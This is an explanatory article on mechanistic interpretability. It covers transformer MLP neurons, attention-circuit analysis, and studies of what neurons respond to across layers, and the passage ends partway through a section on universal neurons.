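# Why MLP layers in large language models are hard to interpret

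## What an MLP layer is and the terms needed to discuss it

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and gives a probability to each piece of text that could come next. Almost all are transformers, which stack dozens of blocks, each with an attention layer followed by an MLP layer. MLP stands for multilayer perceptron, an old name for a simple neural network, and many papers call the MLP layer a feedforward layer. What a model does depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Mechanistic interpretability is the field that tries to reverse engineer those weights into steps a person can follow. MLP layers hold about two thirds of a standard transformer's layer weights, but researchers could explain parts of the attention layers years before they could say much about the MLP layers, and they still disagree about why.

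### From text to prediction

A model given the text "Michael Jordan plays" first cuts it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) used a list of 50,257 tokens. Lists have grown since, and Meta's report *Muse Glimmer 30B* (2026) describes an open model of that name with 202,048. Every token on the list has its own vector, a row of numbers learned in training. The model looks up the vector for each token in the text, a step called the embedding. The length of the vector, usually written d, is the width of the model, and in Muse Glimmer it is 6,656.

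An embedding takes no account of context. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, compare it to a basic definition of the token, good enough for simple guesses such as "pie" after "apple". Everything else has to come from the layers, and they deliver it by addition. Each token position has a running vector, the residual stream, which starts out as the embedding. Every attention and MLP layer takes the current vector as its input, computes something from it and adds the result back in. At any depth the stream is therefore the embedding plus the outputs of all layers so far, and as Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, stress, the layers have no other channel between them. (The model also rescales the vector before each layer uses it, a detail that matters little here.)

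An attention layer consists of many attention heads working in parallel. Each head moves information between positions. It scores how relevant each earlier token is to the current one, mixes information from those tokens in proportion to their scores, and adds the result to the current token's stream. In an example from Beckmann and Queloz, the embedding of "bank" fits both a financial institution and a riverbank, and heads resolve the ambiguity by adding information from the nearby words "water", "mud" and "fish". In "Michael Jordan plays", a head at the position of "Jordan" can add the information that the previous token was "Michael".

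The MLP layer comes next and applies the same weights to each position separately. It gets information about other tokens only through what the attention heads have already added to the stream. At "Jordan", it processes a vector that by now carries some information about both names.

After the last block, the model multiplies the final vector by one more matrix, the unembedding, to get a score, or logit, for every token the model can produce. The softmax function turns these logits into probabilities that sum to one. If the model predicts well, "basketball" gets one of the highest probabilities. Because the final vector is a sum, the logits are a sum too. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) writes them as a sum of contributions from each head, each MLP layer and the original embedding, so a researcher can examine how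 much any single component contributed to the score for "basketball".

### Inside the layer

The standard MLP layer is two matrix multiplications with a simple nonlinear step between them:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}} \cdot \text{act}(W_{\text{in}}\,x + b)$$

Here x is the residual stream vector at one position. The matrix $W_{\text{in}}$ converts its d numbers into a longer list, typically of 4d numbers, and b is a list of constants added to them, which many recent models omit. The activation function, act, then transforms each number separately. The simplest choice is ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves positive numbers unchanged. GELU is a smoothed version of ReLU. The matrix $W_{\text{out}}$ converts the resulting list back to d numbers, which the model adds to the residual stream.

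Each entry in the long list is a neuron. Written neuron by neuron, the formula becomes

$$\text{MLP}(x) = \sum_i \text{act}(w_{\text{in}}^{(i)} \cdot x + b_i)\; w_{\text{out}}^{(i)}$$

and this version is the one to keep in mind. Neuron i has a vector of input weights, with which it reads from the stream: it multiplies each number in x by the matching weight and adds up the products, so that the total is large when x points the same way as the weights. The activation function turns that total into a single number, the neuron's activation. The neuron also has a vector of output weights, and it writes to the stream by adding a copy of that vector, scaled by the activation. A neuron is thus a reader joined to a writer, with one number passing from the first to the second.

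Suppose the stream at some position contains two quantities: is_Jordan, which is 1 if the current token is "Jordan" and 0 otherwise, and is_Michael, which is 1 if the previous token was "Michael" and 0 otherwise. If a neuron's input weights give each quantity a weight of 1, and its bias is −1, its activation is `ReLU(is_Michael + is_Jordan − 1)`.

| Text | is_Michael | is_Jordan | Sum minus 1 | Activation |
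|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tim Duncan | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Michael Duncan | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Tim Jordan | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Michael Jordan | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The neuron is an AND gate. If its output weights point in the direction the model uses for "plays basketball", it adds that information only for Michael Jordan.

The ReLU makes this possible. Without it, the layer could only add separate contributions from the first name and the surname, so its outputs for Michael Jordan and Tim Duncan would have to add up to the same total as its outputs for Michael Duncan and Tim Jordan. The first two names belong to basketball players, so the two made-up names would together have to produce as much output for basketball as the real ones. The AND gate comes from Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which used it to illustrate a hypothesis about how language models recall the sport an athlete plays.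 It is an idealization, and the team did not find that exact neuron in a model.

Most current models use a variant, the gated MLP, in which each neuron multiplies two readings together:

$$\text{MLP}(x) = W_{\text{out}}\,(\text{act}(W_{\text{gate}}\,x) \odot W_{\text{in}}\,x)$$

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two lists entry by entry. A gated neuron therefore has two input vectors and one output vector. *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space* (Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva, 2026) calls the input vectors "readers" and the output vector a "writer". A gated neuron can build the AND gate without a bias. If one reader picks up is_Michael and the other is_Jordan, and the activation function is ReLU, the product is 1 only when both are 1.

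Shazeer (2020) introduced the gated layer for transformers in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, which compared otherwise matched models trained to fill in missing stretches of text. After 524,288 training steps, the error on unseen text (the log-perplexity, where lower is better) was 1.677 with ReLU and 1.636 with SwiGLU, a gated version that uses a smooth activation function called Swish. Shazeer offered no explanation for the improvement. *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) lists PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen among the model families that use SwiGLU. Gating makes neurons harder to interpret because the two readings can each be positive or negative, and a gated neuron can behave quite differently in each of the four combinations (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026, *GLUScope*).

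### How many neurons there are

Most of a transformer's weights are in its MLP layers. In the standard design, attention has four d by d matrices, or 4d² weights. Three of the matrices are used to compute the scores and fetch the information, and the fourth writes the result back to the stream. An MLP layer with 4d neurons has one matrix of size 4d by d and another of size d by 4d, or 8d² weights. Attention and the MLP together have 12d² weights, the figure that Kaplan and colleagues use, and two thirds of these are in the MLP. Gating adds a third matrix to the MLP but need not change this proportion. Shazeer cut the number of neurons by a third to compensate, so the three smaller matrices still hold 8d² weights.

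The table applies the same arithmetic to two real models, GPT-3 and Muse Glimmer. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020) gives GPT-3's dimensions.

| | GPT-3 (2020) | Muse Glimmer (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Width d | 12,288 | 6,656 |
| Layers | 96 | 52 |
| Neurons per MLP layer | 49,152 | 19,968 |
| Neurons in the whole model | 4.7 million | 1.04 million |
| Weights in MLP layers | 116 billion | 20.7 billion |
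| Share of all layer weights | 67% | 82% |

Muse Glimmer's MLP share is larger mostly because its attention has relatively few weights. To save memory, the 32 attention heads in each layer share two sets of the keys and values that heads use to find and fetch information, which leaves attention with roughly 2d² weights per layer. The MLP has three matrices and 3d neurons, which gives it 9d² weights. Its share is therefore higher than the two thirds that is accurate for the classic design.

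Neurons are also small compared with attention heads. GPT-3 has 9,216 attention heads, each with about 6.3 million weights. It has 512 times as many neurons, each with 24,576 weights.

### Features and the axes they might lie on

A feature is a property of the input that the model represents internally, such as "this text is French". In the worked case, is_Michael was a feature. Researchers usually picture a feature as a direction in the space of a layer's activations. The further the activation vector extends along that direction, the more strongly the model represents the property. Beckmann and Queloz say that a candidate direction should also meet three conditions to count as a "Golden Gate Bridge" feature. It should respond to the bridge however the text describes it, it should respond most strongly to the bridge rather than to landmarks in general, and changing it should change what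 the model writes.

There are infinitely many directions to search for the right ones. The search would be much easier if the right directions lay along the coordinate axes, because we could then interpret each number in a vector separately. Whether we have any reason to expect this depends on which vector we are looking at.

The architecture does not give the residual stream a privileged basis, meaning a set of axes that are more likely to be meaningful than other directions. Suppose the stream had only two numbers, one layer wrote (1, 1) to it, and a later neuron read it with input weights (1, 1). The neuron would receive 1×1 + 1×1 = 2. If we rotate the axes by 90 degrees, the written vector and the input weights both become (−1, 1), and the neuron still receives 2. Every number in the stream can change in this way without affecting the model's predictions, as long as everything that reads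 from the stream or writes to it is rotated too.

The same trick fails inside the MLP layer. Suppose two neurons have computed totals of (1, 1), just before the ReLU. ReLU leaves these unchanged, and output weights of (1, 1) give 2 as before. After the quarter turn, the totals are (−1, 1), ReLU changes them to (0, 1), and the turned output weights (−1, 1) give 1. The answer changes because ReLU acts on each axis separately, which makes the choice of axes matter. The entry-by-entry product in a gated layer also makes it matter. MLP activations therefore have a privileged basis, which is a set of axes that the architecture singles out, while the residual stream does not.

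Trained models mostly bear this out. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, compared small transformers trained independently and found that they compute the same function in residual stream coordinates that differ by an essentially random rotation. A single matrix multiplication aligns each pair of models. However, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, report that some individual coordinates of the stream do stand out. They tentatively attribute this to Adam, the usual algorithm for adjusting weights in training, which scales its adjustments coordinate by coordinate. A follow-up post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, explains the reasoning with a thought experiment in which a network is rotated, trained, and rotated back. Plain gradient descent gives the same model as it would have without the rotation, but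 Adam gives a different one, so the training method can favor particular axes of the stream even though the architecture does not.

A privileged basis makes it plausible, but not certain, that features line up with neurons, and often they don't. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) describe a neuron that responds to cat heads, the fronts of cars and paws. They acknowledge that these might have something deep in common, but think it more likely that the network has grouped several unrelated features. A neuron that responds to multiple unrelated features is called polysemantic, and one that responds to a single feature is called monosemantic. One proposed explanation for polysemantic neurons is superposition, the hypothesis that a layer represents more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions.

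Google DeepMind's team found a probable case in its work on athletes. A neuron in layer 5 responded more to baseball players than to other athletes, and in news articles it responded to baseball in general. On Wikipedia it also responded to the word "External" in "External Links" and to "goal" in "football goalkeeping". The team did not look into this closely.

That neuron belongs to a circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out a particular behavior. In this circuit, attention heads in the first two layers bring the athlete's first name to the position of the surname, five MLP layers turn the pair of names into a sport, and a head in layer 16 passes the sport on toward the output. Researchers use ablation to test how much a circuit depends on one of its parts. They replace the part's activation with zero, its average, or its value on some other input, and measure how the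 model's output changes. Setting the baseball neuron to its average value raised the model's loss on baseball players, a measure of its prediction error, from 0.167 to 0.284. The typical probability it gave the right answer fell from about 85 percent to 75 percent. Setting the same neuron to zero raised the loss to 0.559, which corresponds to a probability of about 57 percent. The damage from an ablation therefore depends a good deal on the replacement value, since zero may be far from anything the later layers normally receive from that neuron.

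## Why attention could be reverse engineered and MLP layers could not

In December 2021, Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic published *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, which presented a way to reverse engineer small transformers. The method depended on leaving out the MLP layers, and the models they trained had only one or two layers of attention heads between the embedding and the unembedding. They made this choice partly because attention was new to people who had previously studied image networks, and partly because they had had "much less success in understanding MLP layers so far".

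### Multiplying out a model

An attention head copies information between positions in proportions set by its attention pattern. The copying is linear, so copying a sum gives the sum of the copies. The pattern is not linear, because a softmax produces it. But if we run the model once, record every head's pattern, and run it again with those patterns fixed, the logits in the second run are a linear function of the tokens (leaving aside the rescaling before each layer). We can then expand that function into a sum of separate terms.

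Let $t_i$ stand for the token at position i, written as a list of zeros with a single 1 at that token's place in the vocabulary. For a model with one attention layer, the expansion is

$$\text{logits}_i = W_U W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\,\left(W_U W^h_{OV} W_E\right) t_j$$

Here $W_E$ is the embedding and $W_U$ the unembedding. $A^h_{ij}$ is the weight that head h gives to position j when it writes to position i, and $W^h_{OV}$ combines the two matrices the head uses to read information at one position and write it at another.

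The first term is the direct path from the current token to a prediction. It often covers pairs such as "Barack" and "Obama", which don't follow from any general rule of grammar. Every other term is a path through one head, and the product in brackets is a table with a row and a column for each token in the vocabulary. The table shows how much attending to a token raises or lowers the score of each possible next token. The residual stream no longer appears, and its numbers don't need to be interpreted, because every table relates tokens to tokens.

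The attention pattern has its own table. Before the softmax, the score between positions i and j is $t_i^\top W_E^\top W^h_{QK} W_E\, t_j$, so the table has one number for each pair of tokens, which determines how strongly the head attends from one to the other. Researchers can use the two tables together to read off rules about three tokens, which Elhage and colleagues call skip-trigrams. For example, if the current token is "K" and "Israel" appeared earlier, "nes" becomes more likely to come next (the Israeli parliament is the Knesset).

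The tables also explained mistakes. If a single head makes "mind" more likely after "keep … in" and "bay" more likely after "keep … at", it must also favor "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind". This happens because one table connects "keep" with "in" and "at", the other connects "keep" with "mind" and "bay", and neither connects all three words. The team often found errors of this kind. Most of what the heads did was simpler. In one model, 10 of the 12 heads were largely copying, according to a summary measure based on eigenvalues, meaning they made a token more likely to appear because it had appeared before.

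### Two layers and induction heads

A second attention layer adds more paths. A model with 12 heads in each layer has one direct path, 24 paths through a single head and 144 through a pair of heads. The paths through pairs mattered little. When Elhage and colleagues ran the model repeatedly with fixed attention patterns and cut off the longer paths, the loss hardly changed.

The important step was how the second layer computed its attention scores, which depend on the residual stream after the first layer has written to it. One first-layer head attended mainly to the previous token, so each position carried information about the token before it, and some second-layer heads used that information. Quanta Magazine's *Researchers Gain New Understanding From Simple AI* (2022) illustrates the mechanism with a made-up name, in a sentence that begins "Doctor Gigamuru went to the store because Doctor".

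1. At "Gigamuru", the first-layer head writes that the previous token was "Doctor".
2. At the second "Doctor", the second-layer head gives a high score to any position whose previous token was "Doctor", and so attends to "Gigamuru".
3. The same head copies what it attends to, which raises the logit for "Gigamuru".

Elhage and colleagues named the second-layer head an induction head. A one-layer model could not complete this sentence, because its tables hold only associations from training and the name never occurred there. To test this explanation, they gave the two-layer model a sequence of random tokens, repeated three times. The statistics of English could not help with such text, but the induction heads still attended to the right places.

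The finding also held in larger models. Neel Nanda, one of the paper's authors, said in a 2023 interview on AXRP, a podcast about AI safety research, that the researchers had found induction heads in every transformer they examined, up to about 13 billion parameters. The heads formed during the same short stretch of training in which the models became good at using text from far back in the prompt.

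### Where the expansion stops

Add an MLP layer to the one-layer model and much of the algebra survives. The total that enters neuron n, before the activation function, expands just as the logits did:

$$\text{total}_n = w_{\text{in}}^{(n)} \cdot W_E\, t_i \;+\; \sum_h \sum_{j \le i} A^h_{ij}\; w_{\text{in}}^{(n)} \cdot W^h_{OV} W_E\, t_j \;+\; b_n$$

This is another table, with one number per token for how much that token excites or inhibits the neuron, and another set of these numbers for each attention head that might pass the token's information to the neuron. The neuron's effect on the output is also simple. Multiplying its output weights by the unembedding gives a fixed list with one number per vocabulary token, and the neuron's activation scales the whole list.

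We have a table from tokens to the neuron and a table from the neuron to the logits. In an attention-only model we would multiply two such tables together, but here the activation function between them prevents that. The AND gate for "Michael Jordan" outputs 0 for either name alone and 1 for both, so a sum with one term per token cannot reproduce it.

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a table with a row for each ordered pair would need 2.5 billion rows, and a table covering names three tokens long would need 125 trillion. The problem is worse in a deep model, because many attention and MLP layers may have already written to the residual stream that a neuron reads, so its activation can depend on almost anything earlier in the text.

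The remaining option is to find out what the activation in the middle stands for. In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues compare a network's weights to a compiled program and its activations to the program's variables. A line of code makes sense only to someone who knows what its variables represent. Attention-only models were an exception because rewriting them eliminated the variables, but nonlinear layers are "not amenable to such tricks".

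In 2021 the team still had reasons to be optimistic about MLP neurons. An MLP layer has a privileged basis and usually has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. Information can also bypass the layer, so there seemed to be less need for a single neuron to represent several features. In practice many neurons were polysemantic, and the researchers struggled to form hypotheses about them. By mid-2022 they reported that, despite significant effort, they had made "very little progress" on the first MLP layer of any model.

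### Few heads, many neurons

Even without the algebra, heads would have been easier to study, because there are far fewer of them. At one minute each, a researcher could look at all 9,216 heads in GPT-3 in about a month of working days, but its 4.7 million neurons would take almost forty years. Heads are also easier to visualize, because a researcher can draw a head's attention pattern over the text to show what it does. On AXRP, Nanda gave the example of heads that attend to the previous token, which a program can find by averaging how much attention each head gives to that position. A neuron has no comparable display, only an activation at each token, so a researcher has to work out what the tokens that activate it have in common.

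Heads and neurons also differ in how a narrow task spreads across them. An early example is *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (Hanna, Liu and Variengien, 2023), one of the first studies to identify a specific role for MLP layers in a circuit of a real language model. The study gave the 12-layer GPT-2 small sentences such as "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which any two-digit number above 32 would sensibly continue. On average, the model assigned valid years a total probability 81.7 percentage points higher than invalid ones.

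To find the components responsible, they used path patching. They ran the model on the same sentence with the start year changed to end in 01. Then, along one chosen route through the network, they replaced a component's original output with its output on the altered sentence. If the model started to favor years that were too early, that route mattered. The resulting circuit contained seven of the model's 144 attention heads and MLP layers 8 to 11. When everything outside the circuit received the altered sentence, the model kept 89.5 percent of its performance.

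The attention heads carried the start year to the end of the sentence, and the MLP layers did the comparison. Multiplying the outputs of MLP layers 9 and 10 by the unembedding showed that each raised the logits of only the years after the start year. MLP layer 11 raised the logits of roughly the next fifty years, which limits how long the war can last, and MLP layer 8 acted mostly through layers 9 to 11.

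Most of the 3,072 neurons in MLP layer 10 had almost no effect on the task, but no single neuron computed greater-than. A neuron always writes the same vector, scaled up or down, so it can't do this alone when the correct set of years changes with the start year. Added together, the outputs of the ten most important neurons roughly computed the comparison, and adding more made it sharper. The circuit could therefore be described with seven individual attention heads, but it had to include four whole MLP layers.

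Hanna and colleagues got this far because the task suited the method. Every sentence followed one template, the possible answers were two-digit numbers with a natural order, and the important MLP layers sat near the output, where their effect on the logits is easy to compute. They still could not say conclusively how the layers compare two numbers. The layers' input represented the start years in numerical order, but removing the dimensions that held this order barely changed performance, so the order does not seem to explain the comparison. The layers might have memorized which years follow which. The circuit also misfired when a sentence said that something ended in a certain year and started in "17". The model again predicted a later year, although the start had to come before the end.

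Modular addition is the other well-known exception, and here researchers recovered the algorithm itself. Nanda and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, studied a one-layer transformer that had learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by a fixed number p, which in the main model was 113. With p = 113, 100 + 50 gives 37. The network treats numbers as angles on a circle. *Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) sets out the steps. For a handful of frequencies $\omega_k$, each a multiple of 2π/p, the embedding represents a and b by their sines and cosines. The attention and MLP layers then combine these using identities such as

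$$\cos(\omega_k(a+b)) = \cos(\omega_k a)\cos(\omega_k b) - \sin(\omega_k a)\sin(\omega_k b)$$

and the output weights give each candidate answer c a logit built from $\cos(\omega_k(a+b-c))$. When c is the right answer, the cosine equals 1 at every frequency, so that answer gets the highest total.

The evidence for this is unusually good. The map from neurons to logits had about ten meaningful directions, a sine and a cosine for each of five frequencies. The MLP activations along those directions were close to the predicted functions of a + b. Replacing parts of the network with the exact formulas did not hurt performance and sometimes improved it.

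The researchers could do this because the network had properties that a language model lacks. It had one layer and one task, with only 12,769 possible inputs, so they could examine every one. They also did not have to label neurons one by one, because they could use trigonometry to identify the right directions in advance. *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) calls Fourier transforms, the tool that reveals such frequencies, "elegant, but specific to the modular addition task".

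When researchers later applied the same analysis to networks trained to multiply instead of add, they found a clutter of frequencies and took the algorithm to be less interpretable. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) reports that the clutter came from the choice of transform. Using the version suited to multiplication shows that a one-layer transformer converts multiplication into addition, much as a slide rule does with logarithms. The task does not determine the algorithm for addition either. According to *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025), earlier studies had found that different training settings produce different circuits. One-layer MLP networks used about p/2 frequencies, and one-layer transformers used far fewer.

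### An exact linear map for one input

If the activation function blocks the expansion, perhaps one can freeze it, as Elhage and colleagues froze the attention patterns. *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models* (Golden, 2025) does this for complete open models, including their MLP layers. For a given text, the method yields one matrix per input token. Multiplying each token's embedding by its matrix and adding up the results gives the model's final vector, with a relative error below $10^{-13}$. The largest model tested was Qwen 3 14B, and an earlier version of the work, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (2025), included a compressed Llama model with 70 billion parameters.

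The method works because each nonlinear step in these models can be written as A(x)·x, where A(x) is a matrix that depends on the input x. For a given text, Golden records A(x) and treats it as a constant. In a gated MLP layer, this means freezing the gate, act($W_{\text{gate}}\,x$), while $W_{\text{in}}\,x$ still varies with the input.

The gated version of the AND gate shows what freezing loses. Suppose the gate reads is_Michael and the other input reads is_Jordan. For "Michael Jordan" the gate equals 1, so the frozen neuron computes 1 × is_Jordan. For "Tim Jordan" the gate equals 0, so the frozen neuron computes 0 × is_Jordan. Both formulas are exact, but is_Michael appears in neither. The condition we wanted to learn about has been absorbed into the coefficient, which looks like any other constant. We could equally have frozen is_Jordan instead, and then we would have attributed the whole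 output to "Michael". An exact formula for one input therefore doesn't even determine how much each token contributed.

Frozen attention has the same weakness in principle, because freezing also hides the reason for a pattern. In small models, this can be overcome because the table $W_U W^h_{OV} W_E$ stays the same for every text, only the weights $A^h_{ij}$ change, and another readable table explains those weights. A frozen MLP layer has the form $W_{\text{out}}\,D(x)\,W_{\text{in}}\,x$, where $D(x)$ holds one frozen value per neuron. Each neuron's input and output weights also stay the same for every text, but to know what the layer will do with a new text, we need to know which values in $D(x)$ will be large, which requires knowing what each neuron's gate responds to. Freezing therefore moves the problem of understanding activations into $D(x)$ without making it smaller. In Muse Glimmer,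 each layer has 32 attention patterns to explain, compared with 19,968 gate values at every token position.

Golden says the map must be recomputed for every text and becomes "extremely different" a short distance away. Golden proposes computing many such maps and looking for regularities among them. In the map for "The bridge out of Marin is the", the main directions in the later layers of Qwen 3 14B correspond to words such as "bridge", "highway" and "exit". In the early layers the words are unintelligible, so the method helps least with the layers that had been hardest to read.

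### How well anyone understood attention

Attention was not fully understood either. Elhage and colleagues say they understand a one-layer model only in the way one might understand a very large database. They know how it works, but a single head's table has about 2.5 billion entries, too many for anyone to hold in mind. They later found a programming error behind their diagram of how heads in the two-layer model combine. Correcting it did not change the basic mechanism but showed more interaction between heads than they had thought. Two of the induction heads also drew on a head that attended to the last several tokens.

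Even without MLP layers, the path expansion becomes impractical in deep models. At each layer of a model with GPT-3's dimensions, a path can skip the layer or pass through one of 96 heads. Over 96 layers, that gives $97^{96}$ paths, or more than $10^{190}$. Nanda told AXRP that expanding every path was never a reasonable way to interpret a large model, and that researchers should look for the few paths that matter.

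Attention patterns can also mislead. By layer 10, the stream at a token's position may hold information that has little to do with that token, so heavy attention to "cat" need not mean that the head's output depends on the word "cat". Heads with nothing to contribute often attend to the first token of the text, which can make an unimportant "the" look crucial. Heads can also substitute for one another. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, traced how GPT-2 small works out who receives something in a sentence, and found that when some important heads were deleted, heads in a later layer took over their function.

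A similar model may not use heads for the same task. The title of a forum thread, *Understand IOI in GPT-Neo*, describes a model of the same size as doing this task "via composition of MLPs". One participant suspected that in models with many layers, individual heads might be as unreadable as individual neurons. Martin Wattenberg of Harvard, an outside researcher, was also cautious at the time, telling Quanta Magazine that attention was probably "doing a whole lot of stuff that we don't know".

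Researchers had a modest lead in understanding attention. They had exact accounts of very small models, one mechanism that also appeared in large models, and a set of tools for finding more mechanisms. They had nothing equivalent for MLP layers in language models.

### What had to wait

The most direct consequence was that the results for attention could not be extended to explain a whole model. Elhage and colleagues pointed out that even the third of the layer weights outside the MLP layers could not all be understood, because many attention heads use the output of MLP layers or produce input for them. In a note added to the paper in February 2023, Chris Olah, one of its authors, called the lack of progress on MLP layers the paper's biggest weakness. The progress he listed there included other researchers' discovery of a single interpretable neuron, connected with the word "an".

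Research on induction heads met the same obstacle. The researchers could trace an induction head from input to output in a two-layer model. In a large model, they could find the heads and show that they contributed to more abstract uses of context, such as translation between languages. But matching a sentence with its translation requires a representation of meaning, which MLP layers may help to build, so the evidence about large models remained indirect. Jacob Hilton, then at OpenAI, told Quanta Magazine that the researchers were not claiming to explain the entire mechanism, "only that the induction heads seem to be involved".

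The third case was factual recall. In 2022 Kevin Meng, David Bau and colleagues introduced ROME, a method that changes a fact a model will state by altering the weights of one MLP layer. They also had evidence suggesting that, in "The Eiffel Tower is located in the city of", the model combines the pieces of the name at the name's last token, looks up the location there, and later moves it to the end of the sentence. Attention heads move it, and researchers could study that step. When the interviewer on AXRP asked how the model performs the lookup, Nanda could only predict that some neurons respond to the exact sequence of tokens in "Eiffel Tower" and write a feature for Paris. Without an account of the lookup, someone who edited a fact could see that the model's answer had changed but could not tell whether the edit had removed the old fact or only outweighed it with the new one.

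## What neurons respond to in early, middle and late layers

Researchers could describe an MLP layer's neurons one at a time even when they couldn't trace what the layer computes. They usually run a large amount of text through the model, collect the passages that activate a neuron most strongly, and look for something those passages have in common. They can also use the neuron's output weights to find which tokens' logits it raises or lowers.

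In *Softmax Linear Units*, Elhage and colleagues used these methods to study models with up to 64 layers, and reported that early, middle and late neurons tend to have different roles. They trained these models with an activation function called SoLU, which encourages features to line up with neurons. In their ordinary models, they had been unable to find most of what they describe.

### The base64 neuron

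They started with a one-layer model, where only the unembedding comes after the MLP layer, so the list of logits fully describes a neuron's effect (apart from the usual rescaling). In a deeper model, later layers can also use the neuron's output, so the list covers only the neuron's direct effect.

One neuron in this model fired on base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as letters, digits and a few symbols. In base64, "hello world" becomes "aGVsbG8gd29ybGQ=", and strings like this are common in web addresses. The neuron's output weights raised the logits of mixed-case fragments that rarely occur in words, and lowered those of common English words. The neuron therefore implements a rule that a person can state in full, which is to expect more base64 after base64. The researchers guessed this purpose from the passages it fired on and then checked the guess against the weights, so two separate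 pieces of evidence support this reading. They found similar neurons for text in capitals and for a number followed by a comma, as in "12,000".

### The three-part pattern

In the larger models, which had 16, 24, 40 or 64 layers, many early neurons responded to words and phrases split into several tokens. For example, "Trending" is split into "Trend" and "ing", and one neuron fired on the "ing" that completes it. Other early neurons separated different uses of the same token. "Die" has the same embedding whether it is the English verb or a common function word in German, Dutch or Afrikaans. Three neurons fired on it, one for each of those three languages, and none of them fired on the English word. Different neurons also responded to the character `<` in Python code, in HTML or XML, and in chat logs.

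Neurons in the middle layers often responded to more abstract features. One fired on numbers, written as digits or as words, only when they counted people, so it would respond to the number in "seven passengers" but not in "seven miles". Others responded to clauses that describe music, and one seemed to help with reading the columns of plain-text tables.

Late neurons often did the reverse of the early ones. A model writes "nappies" as the tokens "n", "app" and "ies", and one late neuron fired on "n" and raised the logit of "app". Another fired on "st" and raised the logit of "rag", which helps to write "stragglers". Elhage and colleagues call the early job detokenization and the late one retokenization. Their interpretation of the late neurons depends partly on the layer. In a one-layer model, a neuron that fires on "st" and raises "rag" would just reflect which tokens tend to follow each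 other. Near the end of a deep model, it is plausible that earlier layers have already determined the word and that the neuron helps to produce its next token.

The late layers thus seem to mirror the early ones. Early layers have neurons that respond to compound words, and late layers have neurons that turn compound words back into tokens. In effect, these neurons add entries to the model's input and output vocabularies, respectively.

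The team also noticed that neurons could split as models grew. A small model had one neuron for hexadecimal, a way of writing numbers that uses sixteen different digits, whereas a larger model had separate neurons for particular hexadecimal characters, such as "3". Similarly, a neuron for any token that is German in context split into neurons for single German words. Many of these narrower neurons belong to families. A significant number of early neurons had the form "token X in language Y", so two parameters, the token and the language, describe each of them. Grouping neurons into such families could make a catalog of them much shorter. In image networks, where many neurons are rotated copies of each other, researchers have simplified some circuits by a factor of as much as 50 by treating the copies together.

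The survey was exploratory. The researchers didn't compare their models with ordinary ones at this stage, and they say they are not very confident in their theories of most neurons. They later warned that the top passages show only what a neuron responds to when it is strongly active. A neuron that seems to respond only to "Trending" in its top twenty passages may respond to other things when it is less active. Other studies are therefore needed to establish whether the pattern holds in ordinary models and under stricter tests.

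### Early layers in ordinary models

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) studied neurons from an ordinary 16-layer model trained on Wikipedia. They chose ten neurons at random from each layer and asked graduate students in language processing to look for patterns in the 25 passages that activated each neuron most. A pattern counted if it occurred in at least three of the 25. In layers 1 to 9, most of the patterns were shallow, and often the passages ended in the same word. One neuron in layer 1 responded to passages that ended in "substitutes", whatever they were about. To check this, the researchers removed single words from the top passages of 1,600 neurons. Removing the last word changed the neurons' activation less in the upper layers than in the lower ones.

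This model's tokens were whole words, so it had no split words to put back together. Its early neurons still depended mostly on the latest word, so rejoining split words can't be the only reason early layers respond to individual words.

Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) got a similar result with a stricter test in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, which studied OPT, a family of models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. OPT uses ReLU, so each neuron is either off, with an activation of exactly zero, or on. They counted a neuron as a token detector if a group of at most five tokens accounted for at least 95 percent of its activations, and if it came on at least 95 percent of the time when one of those tokens appeared. The largest model had 5,351 such neurons, and most responded to variants of one word, such as "weather" and "Weather". Successive layers mostly covered different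 words, so the largest model had detectors for over 10,000 tokens in total, although no single layer covered more than about 1,500.

More than 80 percent of these detectors also suppressed the tokens that triggered them, which the three-part pattern doesn't mention. For example, the neuron for "weather" lowered the logit of "weather" itself and raised the logits of "patterns" and "conditions", which are likely next words. This makes sense because the residual stream has to end up as a prediction of the next token, and information about the current token eventually interferes with that prediction.

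Erasing is not typical of early neurons, however. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, compared the input and output weights of neurons in 12 models. A neuron adds more of what it has detected if the two point in similar directions, and removes it if they point in opposite directions. Neurons that add dominated the early-middle layers, while later layers tended more towards removal. Gerstner and Schütze connect the early adding with factual recall, in which early layers first build up a fuller representation of the thing mentioned. Token detectors that erase the current word are a small and unusually clear-cut group, which may be why the two studies give different impressions.

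Another approach is to look for neurons that reappear when a model is trained again. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) compared five copies of GPT-2 that differed only in their random starting weights. For each neuron, they searched the other copies for the neuron whose activations correlated with it most over 100 million tokens. They subtracted the correlation obtained with random mixtures of neurons, and called a neuron universal if the remainder was above 0.5.

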